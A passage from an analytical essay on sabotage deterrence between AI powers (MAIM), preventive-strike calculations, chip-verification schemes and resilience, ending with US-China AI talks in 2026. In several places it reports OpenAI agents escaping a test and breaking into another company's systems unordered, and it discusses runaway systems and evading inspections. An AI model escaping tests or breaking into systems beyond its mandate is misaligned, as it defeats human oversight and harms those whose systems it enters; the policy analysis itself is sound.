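With D back at 100, an 80% chance of success raises the threshold from 20% to 25%, and a 50% chance raises it to 40%. If the chance of success is below 20%, the state never strikes, however sure it is about its rival. This is part of the case for the resilience strategies that Mazarr and Frelinger and Mueller favour.

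Fearon suggests that better hacking could make leaders less confident in any complicated military operation, because they could not rule out that someone had tampered with their own systems. If both sides worried about this roughly equally, it would slightly favor peace.

### Waiting for better evidence

A state can also wait for better intelligence before deciding whether to strike. Suppose domination by the rival would be a loss of 100 and a strike would itself be a loss of 20. The state puts the chance of a breakout at 40% and the chance that a strike would work at 80%, and its spies will soon be able to tell for certain whether the rival has begun a recursion. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 40. Striking now has an expected loss of 28, which is 20 for the strike plus 8 for the remaining 8% chance of domination. If the state waits for the report and strikes only if the recursion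 has begun, its expected loss is 16, because it avoids an unnecessary strike.

But the report may come too late. Let w be the chance that the state can still stop the rival after reading it. The expected loss from waiting is then 40 − 24w, so waiting is better than an immediate strike only if w is above 50%. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of confidence.

| Chance of a breakout | Expected loss if the state strikes now | If it does nothing | If it waits and the report is in time | How likely the report must be to come in time for waiting to be better than striking |
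|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 26 | 30 | 12 | 22% |
| 40% | 28 | 40 | 16 | 50% |
| 60% | 32 | 60 | 24 | 78% |
| 80% | 36 | 80 | 32 | 92% |

If the window is shorter than the time to the next report, w is zero and waiting is no better than doing nothing. The state would then strike at once in every row of the table. It would also strike at 40% confidence if it thought the window was slightly more likely than not to close before the report arrived.

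The report must also arrive early enough to act on. The rival in the earlier example needed 4 weeks to decide and 2 to attack. If the window closes in 12 weeks and the report is due in 8, the attack will come in week 14, two weeks too late. A state that has already prepared its attack and decided when to use it can wait longer. This is an argument for such preparations, though they may alarm the other side.

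No real report would be certain. If it catches 80% of recursions and wrongly flags 10% of harmless projects, as in the earlier false-alarm example, the expected loss from waiting at 40% confidence rises from 16 to 22. To justify waiting, the report's chance of arriving in time must then be at least about 67%, up from 50%.

Waiting can also weaken the strike. A saboteur with secret access to a rival's network loses that access if engineers find and fix the flaw. If the chance of success fell from 80% to 50%, the drop would cancel the whole benefit of waiting in this example, even if a perfect report arrived in time. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer cyberattacks because they are less violent, but a government may be more tempted to use them early than it would be with missiles, which don't usually become unusable this way.

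RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* observes that uncertainty might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they don't know how large or how close the danger is. In this calculation, doubt about whether a project is dangerous keeps q low, while doubt about how much time is left lowers w. A government would probably have both doubts, and it is hard to say which would matter more.

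### The hair-trigger argument

In a March 2025 commentary, Rehman and colleagues warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Since nobody would know when a rival's project had become critical, each side would watch the other with almost paranoid attention and could easily misread what it saw. Mazarr later called this the worst of MAIM's problems, because both sides would be committed to starting a war over ambiguous conditions.

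He and his colleagues also thought that a state that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could prevent the strike. If a state building superintelligence expects sabotage, it therefore has a reason to hurry. That leaves its rival less time to act, which gives the rival a reason to strike sooner.

The danger grows if each side fears that the other will strike first. A confrontation has *crisis stability* when neither side gains by striking first. Suppose the United States and China each see a 20% chance that the other will break out, which would mean a loss of 100, and each could stop it 80% of the time. A strike would prevent an average loss of 16 but do the attacker 20 in harm, so neither attacks. Now suppose that being hit first would add a loss of 30, which a country could avoid by striking before the other does. If each sees a 10% chance that the other is about to strike, striking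 prevents an average loss of 19, still less than the harm it brings. At 20%, it prevents a loss of 22, and both have reason to attack, although neither has learned anything new about the other's AI.

Such fears could start easily. In August 2026, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes for CNAS, a Washington think tank, urged American officials to run a scenario exercise on how they might keep China from building AGI and at what point they would act. The options to study included preventive strikes on data centres. Eight days later, the OECD's database of AI incidents had an AI-generated entry about the report, headed *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). Officials in Beijing would presumably read the original, but they would still have to judge whether Washington was studying strikes or preparing them.

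The comparison with a nuclear standoff exaggerates the danger in one respect. A nuclear first strike destroys weapons the enemy would otherwise use, so each side worries about losing its arsenal before it can fire. Wrecking a data centre leaves the enemy's missiles and hackers intact. A country that was attacked first could still sabotage the attacker's project and restore the balance, so it has less reason to strike early.

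This comfort holds only while a country can carry out sabotage without its best AI. If the systems in its data centres also run its cyberattacks and defend its networks, an enemy that destroys the data centres disarms it too. This is realistic, since by July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems without anyone ordering them to.

Fearon thinks leaders are unlikely to calmly plan a nuclear first strike, even if AI improves its chances of success. He worries more about mutual fear during an intense crisis or at the start of a war. The crisis need not be about AI. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry to coerce it or weaken its economy. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, Iranian state media gave a military reason for the attack on Amazon's site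 in Bahrain, saying that the site supported American military and intelligence operations. A country whose data centres were attacked might not know whether the enemy wanted to hamper its army or to protect the enemy's own recursive self-improvement.

Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND collection that the greatest danger is a long period of ambiguity before AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, who also contributed to the collection, thinks speed is itself dangerous because it makes competitors cut corners. Suppose the risk of a mistaken attack is 2% each month. The chance of at least one is then about 70% over a five-year race and 22% over a one-year race. But if shorter warning raises the monthly risk to 10%, the chance over the one-year race is 72%, so the faster race is no safer. Kreps's argument also depends on the race becoming more open as it gets faster,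 but a builder that fears sabotage has good reason to keep its work secret.

### Who would attack

MAIM assumes that the lagging state is the likely attacker. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) set out the variables that affect the risk of preventive war and examine three scenarios for how the pressure to attack might lead to one. They judge the probability of war to be low but, contrary to MAIM's assumption, think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent somebody else's. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats this conclusion for preventive attacks in general.

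The strike-or-wait calculation suggests one reason this might be right. A country that already has AGI knows the technology works, and it may also be better at attacking its rival and defending itself afterwards. If its chance of success were 95% instead of 80%, and its loss from striking were 10 instead of 20, it would attack at about 11% confidence instead of 25%. The lagging country can foresee this, which gives it another reason to act before the leader succeeds.

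Leaders will feel these pressures only if they expect AI to become extremely powerful. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, describes a dilemma for people who advise governments. Explaining how much AI could change the world may make an attack more likely, but if they keep quiet, they have to hope that the machines bring stability when they arrive.

RAND has also studied the race with game theory. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety, without knowing what the other chose. In the model, exactly one country develops AGI.

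For example, suppose that developing AGI first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. If the countries move at the same speed, each has a 50% chance of winning, but one that accelerates alone has a 75% chance. AGI built in a hurry lowers the payoff to both countries by 1. The average payoffs are as follows.

| | The other keeps the baseline pace | The other accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| A country keeps the baseline pace | 6 | 3.25 |
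| It accelerates | 7.25 | 5 |

Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, so both accelerate and get 5, when they would have got 6 by both keeping the baseline pace. If the harm from hurried AGI is 3 instead of 1, a country that accelerates against a slower rival gets only 5.75, so it keeps the baseline pace if the other does but still accelerates if the other does. Abraham and colleagues also find that cooperation becomes more stable when countries think the downsides of racing outweigh the advantage of being first, but that they may race anyway.

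The game doesn't include sabotage, but it is easy to add. With the harm at 1, accelerating raises a country's payoff by 1.25 against a slower rival and by 1.75 against one that is also accelerating. If both countries expected sabotage to lower an accelerating country's payoff by more than 1.75 on average, neither would accelerate. This is roughly what MAIM's proponents hope for.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic. In the simplest version of his game between the United States and China, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. Cooperation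 becomes possible when the game includes growing risks that both countries share, such as AI misuse or loss of control over AI.

Under MAIM, a country can avoid sabotage by holding back. If its rivals sabotage it anyway, as in Root's simplest game, it gains nothing by holding back. These models help identify which assumptions lead to conflict, but the players' payoffs are also assumptions, so the models can't be used to estimate how likely a real attack is.

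Games with human players suggest that some people would choose to attack. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military action to stop the front-runner from deploying transformative AI. Attacks in a game kill no one, so players may be more willing to attack than real leaders would be.

### Deterring the saboteur

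A state considering sabotage must expect retaliation. Mueller thinks threatening retaliation may be cheaper than protecting every data centre, since the United States already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. Crippling the American AI industry with missiles would take more than a few small attacks, and the attacker would risk a nuclear response. But he is certain that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to provoke one, and nobody can be sure in advance where that threshold is.

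Let P be the cost of the punishment and a the chance that the saboteur suffers it. A strike now makes sense only if

q × s × D > C + a × P.

At 40% confidence and an 80% chance of success, the left side is 32 and C is 20, so a × P must be at least 12 to deter the strike. A punishment of 12 is enough if the saboteur is certain to suffer it, but if a covert saboteur has only a 20% chance of being identified and punished, the punishment must be at least 60. With the same 20% chance, only a punishment of at least 260, more than twice as bad as being dominated, would deter a saboteur that is 90% sure of its rival's breakout.

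The threat of retaliation is least effective against a desperate state. Mueller gives the example of Japan, whose leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He thinks it plausible that Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they faced a decisive defeat in the race to AGI.

The threat of retaliation in kind may not deter a first strike either. A country that is losing the race loses little by sacrificing its own AI industry to destroy the leader's, and Russia has the least to lose. The victim would have to threaten something more valuable than data centres, and the saboteur may doubt that the victim would carry out the threat.

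Mueller says a state could make its threats more believable by placing the assets a rival might attack near civilians, so that an attack looks more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend the opposite, placing AI data centres far from cities. This would save lives if sabotage escalated to missile strikes, and it makes the threat of sabotage more credible. But it also reduces the loss from striking (C). If C fell from 20 to 10, a state with an 80% chance of success would attack at 12.5% confidence instead of 25%.

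Strong retaliation would make mistaken attacks less likely, but would also weaken MAIM. If a × P were 36, the state would strike only when it was at least 70% confident. It would then tolerate a project that it thought 60% likely to end in its subjugation, and a builder that knew this would have less to fear. A high threshold works well if the state has time to become confident, but it probably wouldn't have time in a recursion that lasts a few weeks.

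### Whether any race would have these dangers

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers. This is partly convincing, since American officials considered bombing China's nuclear programme without any doctrine of mutual sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja also hope that the right measures can turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence.

But governments that adopt MAIM would also prepare attacks and come to see them as normal, so they might attack more readily. Suppose that without MAIM there is a 60% chance that somebody starts a recursion and a 50% chance that a rival then attacks it, so the overall chance of an attack is 30%. If MAIM raises the chance that a rival attacks a recursion to 80%, it reduces the overall chance only if it also cuts the chance of a recursion to below 37.5%. That chance would have to fall even further to offset mistaken attacks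 on harmless projects. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers, but MAIM has to prevent many recursions to make attacks less likely overall.

Talks would help. In the example of mutual fear, lowering each side's estimate of the chance of an imminent attack from 20% to 10% was enough to prevent both strikes, and a phone call might achieve that even if neither side revealed anything about its AI. CNAS reports that American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

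An escalation ladder would help less when warning is short, because a state with time for only one attack has a strong reason to make it a large one.

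## Inspection, earlier limits and resilience as remedies

A government would be less tempted to attack early if inspections let it learn of a recursion sooner, limits on chips gave it longer to respond, or resilience left it with less to fear from responding late. Resilience means protecting a country and its AI industry well enough to survive a rival's success or attack. But these remedies partly conflict, because a well-protected AI project is hard to inspect or sabotage.

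### How much time inspections could save

The rival in the earlier example needed 8 weeks to detect a recursion, 4 to decide and 2 to attack. Suppose on-site inspectors cut detection to 1 week, a response agreed in advance cuts the decision to 1 week, and a joint off-switch, which either government could use to stop the chips, replaces the attack. The table shows the fastest recursion the rival could still stop if five years of progress at today's pace separate the red line from superintelligence.

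| Arrangement | Weeks to detect | Weeks to decide | Weeks to act | Total weeks | Fastest pace it can handle (today's = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying alone | 8 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 18 |
| Inspectors at the site | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 37 |
| Inspectors and an agreed response | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 65 |
| The same with a joint off-switch | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 130 |

These numbers are invented, but they show that inspections help most when the decision and the response are also quick. Altman's more extreme example, a decade of research in a month, is 120 times today's pace. Only the last arrangement would be fast enough for that, with about a day to spare.

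Inspectors would also raise fewer false alarms than spies, so a government would have less reason to attack a harmless project.

### How the checks would work

Hendrycks and Khoja name two checks, one on where chips are and one on what data centres are doing. To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key in its hardware and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the key. Nvidia had built optional location-checking software by the end of 2025. A location check can reveal smuggled chips, but not what chips are computing.

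Inspectors could find that out by repeating a sample of the work. The developer would save copies of a model at regular intervals and record the code and data it used between them. Inspectors would choose some intervals at random, rerun them on their own machines and check whether they got the same model. If the developer had falsified 5% of its records, 60 random checks would catch it about 95% of the time. The inspectors would also need a complete count of the chips, since the developer could do secret work on unrecorded machines. Even with accurate records, they would still have to judge whether the work had crossed the red line, which METR found difficult despite extensive access to Anthropic.

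A cruder check would restrict the connections between chips. To train a large model on thousands of chips, the chips must exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers customers can run on a few. Inspectors could allow only slow links between small groups of chips, without having to read any code. However, newer training methods such as Google's need much less communication, and a recursion of small experiments might fit within the restrictions.

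People can't read everything that AI researchers do, but an AI inspector could examine a developer's code and records on site. It would protect the developer's other secrets by reporting only whether it had found a violation. Both governments would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspecting model. A government might also hesitate to give any AI agent access to its most sensitive data centre after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into another company.

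Manufacturers could build a joint off-switch by designing chips that run only with a licence that both governments renew every week. Either government could then stop the work by refusing to renew. A government might misuse this power to hold back a competitor, but it would also set back its own work if the switch stopped both countries' largest sites at once. The switch would also be an extremely attractive target for hackers.

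Most of this was not ready in 2026. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concluded in 2025 that states could eventually use six largely independent verification methods, which rely on security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. But engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argued that governments could do more immediately, because inspectors with physical access can often substitute for missing technology. A government in a hurry could therefore start by sending people to count chips and examine records, though it would have to wait much longer for an off-switch it could trust.

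### From spying to inspections

Hendrycks and colleagues would use the threat of sabotage to get inspectors into a rival's data centres. MIRI calls this circular because a state can't see a violation without the inspectors. MIRI also warns that any transparency gained through coercion would need the utmost scrutiny. A developer who admits inspectors under threat of attack has a strong incentive to hide the relevant facilities from them.

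Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with what each country can do alone, including espionage and sabotage, and "mature into a system of international verification". They doubt that governments will rush to set up inspections without a strong reason, but expect them to have one in the danger of mutual sabotage. They also argue that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

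This answers the charge of circularity, because spies see enough to make the first threats credible, but inspections could still come too late. The superpowers first accepted on-site inspections of their nuclear missiles in a 1987 treaty, more than forty years after the first atomic bomb. Governments negotiating over AI might move faster, but they would have to rely on spies until they reached an agreement, and a recursion could begin before then.

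### Agreements not to harden

Inspections help a rival only if it can still act on what it learns. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. An agreement to avoid such hardening would keep p, the chance that rivals can stop a project, high enough to deter its builder.

Governments could enforce part of this agreement fairly easily, because satellites can spot the digging for a large bunker years before it is finished. But satellites can't show whether a company has fixed the flaws in its network, and no sensible company would leave a known flaw open because a foreign government wanted it to. A rule against hardening would therefore work better for buildings than for computer security, although Hendrycks and colleagues would prefer states to use cyberattacks rather than missiles.

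The agreement would also leave data centres exposed to countries that hadn't signed it. Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf during a war that had nothing to do with superintelligence. An American government that had promised China not to protect its data centres would find that promise hard to justify after an attack by someone else. It might reserve the right to install drone defences, but those could also help against a Chinese attack.

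### Limits on chips and training

MIRI would set the red line earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of chips. A state that crossed such a line would still have to build a site and train its models before it could begin a recursion, so its rivals would have more time to respond.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI published a draft agreement in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead it. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a hundredth of what developers had already used for some of their largest models. Countries would have to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips under monitoring. People could keep using existing models that were safe.

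How much time the limits would gain depends mostly on how many chips a cheat could hide. An H100 can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, which gives the following times.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 500 years |
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 41 weeks |
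| 100,000 | 7 hours | 4 weeks |

A cluster small enough to escape monitoring is therefore nearly useless for large training runs. A rival that needed 14 weeks to respond would have enough time against a hidden site of 10,000 if it noticed the site soon after training began. If the site had 100,000, the rival would have to find it while its owner was still building it or arranging its power supply. Koopmanschap and Barten thought an observer could not rule out hidden sites of either size. Even a run of 10^26 operations would not by itself produce superintelligence, so the cheater would need more time than the table shows.

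Better algorithms would weaken the limit. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then in just over four years a permitted run could match what a run of 10^26 operations achieves today. The draft therefore also prohibits research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. If this slowed the gains to 30% a year, reaching that point would take more than 17 years. But a ban on research would be much harder to monitor than a limit on chips, since a researcher can work out a better algorithm without a data centre.

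Chip factories are easier to watch because very few can make advanced AI chips. But more than 20 million of those chips already exist, so a limit on production alone would come rather late, and governments would also have to restrict how developers use them. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in a developer's computing power would slow an intelligence explosion sixfold, turning a 3-week window into 18 weeks. Its range for the slowdown is 3.5 to 8 times, which gives a window of about 10 to 24 weeks, so there might still be too little time for a 14-week response.

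An early limit would delay some of AI's benefits and leave a state with little to lose from sabotage. If the gain from success (V) is 10 and the extra loss from sabotage (L) is only 0.1, sabotage would have to work 99% of the time to deter the state.

MIRI suggests adding inducements, such as a credible promise to share AI's benefits with states that comply. Let B be the value of this reward. A builder that breaks the agreement loses the reward whether or not its project succeeds, so holding back is now better whenever

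p > (V − B)/(V + L).

With V at 10 and L at 0.1, a reward of 3 lowers the required success rate from 99% to about 69%. Offering a reward seems a better way to strengthen an early limit than threatening ever larger attacks. But a promise to share superintelligence later is hard to enforce, so the reward would have to be something states could share immediately, such as access to existing models.

An agreement would also make it easier to justify a response, because a secret data centre would then be good evidence of bad intentions.

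The United States has so far mainly limited other countries' access to chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued rules on 16 November restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said that China had ordered few H200s and was probably many years behind with its own chips.

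One-sided limits don't give China more time to respond to an American recursion, and they may strengthen its motive to respond. In the earlier example, a country six months behind had reason to risk a war once research ran at six times today's pace. If chip controls lengthened that lag to a year, the country would have the same reason at three times today's pace.

### Deterrence by many states

MAIM is mostly about the United States and China, but other countries have as much to lose. MIRI notes that a third country could make the threat but doesn't examine the possibility. Amadori, Alfour and colleagues examine it in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a coalition that could deter even a superpower.

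Such a coalition would have more influence over chips than over finished projects. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan makes most of the best AI chips. Countries like these could slow a superpower's project by withholding supplies, which takes longer to work than a cyberattack but is much less likely to start a war. They would therefore do more good by enforcing an early limit than by enforcing a red line at recursion.

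More states would also make a mistaken attack more likely. If each of ten countries had an independent 5% chance of attacking a harmless project by mistake, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would do so. The coalition could require a vote before anyone acted, but ten governments would probably need more than the 4 weeks that the earlier example allowed for one government to decide.

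### Resilience instead of sabotage

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and would work together on dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also watch foreign AI programmes as closely as it could and keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind.

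The strategy relies mainly on resilience. The United States would hide and disperse parts of its AI industry, defend them against physical and cyberattack, and build in spare capacity so that nobody could destroy the industry in a first strike. It would also protect power grids and other essential services, improve computer security everywhere and train people to cope when systems fail.

Mazarr's model is the Cold War, when he thinks each side's ability to retaliate kept the peace. He wants a country to keep many ways of retaliating, so that no attacker could expect to use superintelligence against it without facing retaliation.

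Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War in AGI Rideout, a strategy they published at RAND in April 2026. They propose making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes and to leave later leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Resilience makes it less important to attack in time. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough can wait for better evidence, and may never need to know exactly when a recursion began. Resilience would also give it some protection against dangers that sabotage between great powers can't prevent. Mazarr expects a series of separate AI-related threats, such as engineered pathogens, attacks on infrastructure and systems that cause harm on their own. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging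 Face are a mild example.

However, protecting AI projects would remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on, and with it a builder's main reason for restraint. Suppose protection lowers the chance that an attack works from 90% to 40%. A rival that would lose 100 by being dominated and 20 by striking would then strike only if it was at least 50% sure of a breakout, instead of about 22%. That is good for peace, but it also makes building more attractive. A builder that gains 10 if its project succeeds and loses an extra 2 if rivals stop it does better to hold back when an attack has a 90% chance of working, but expects to gain 5.2 by going ahead when that chance is 40%.

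Mazarr would accept this because he expects superintelligence to develop too gradually for either side to win outright. If he is wrong about the pace, his strategy offers less protection, because defences that need factories or new equipment could not keep up with a recursion that makes most of its progress in its final weeks. The attacker would face similar delays in building weapons, so the greatest danger would again come from software.

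Hidden and dispersed projects would be even more dangerous if their owners lost control of them. Other countries would find it harder to shut down a runaway system. The owner might too, if the system could keep running at sites designed to survive the loss of other sites.

Mazarr also wants the United States to hide parts of its own AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. These aims would conflict if China followed the same advice, because American intelligence would then see much less. The two countries would have to rely more on promises not to attack, and he admits that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

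MAIM and resilience conflict much less outside the data centres. A country can protect its power grid, hospitals and nuclear command systems without making its AI projects any harder to inspect or disable. This would reduce the harm from noticing a rival's recursion late and still leave the rival's project vulnerable. A government has to choose between MAIM and resilience when it decides whether to protect the AI industry itself.

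### Where governments stood in November 2026

Neither government had publicly adopted a limit on chips for both sides, a promise not to attack the other's AI projects, or MAIM. But they held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington soon afterwards. The White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

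The presidents also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it was unclear how either government could assure the other that an intrusion by runaway AI agents was not a deliberate attack. The channel could help them do so, and might have saved weeks in a case like the Australian Medicare breach. Its value depends on details that were still open, and the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement defined an "incident" and who would answer at each end.

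The talks could also help each side learn how advanced the other is. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials think such talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This is a modest version of the path from spying to verification that Hendrycks and Khoja describe. But Chinese officials can read such reports too, and if they think the Americans come mainly to gather intelligence, they will be careful about what they share.

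Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. Such testing would be useful for products, but it could miss a recursion if the developer never released the models involved.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on AI safety and keeping AI under human control. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still had to decide which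 operations count as major. The understanding resembles Mazarr's promises of restraint more than an inspection agreement. It might slow a rushed decision to attack, but it would not help either side detect a recursion.

A stricter agreement looked unlikely. The Straits Times quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calling an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump opposed what he called "globalist regulation" of AI, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

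On 22 November, however, Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that humanity might lose control of superintelligence and that AI researchers would have to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

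On 21 November the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both governments had confirmed 27 November for the next AI dialogue, so the exchange due by November was scheduled but had not yet taken place. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng had led the first round, and officials were preparing the second within the same trade talks. Economic officials can discuss chips and tariffs together, but a warning about a recursion would also have to reach the people who plan cyberattacks and military strikes. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
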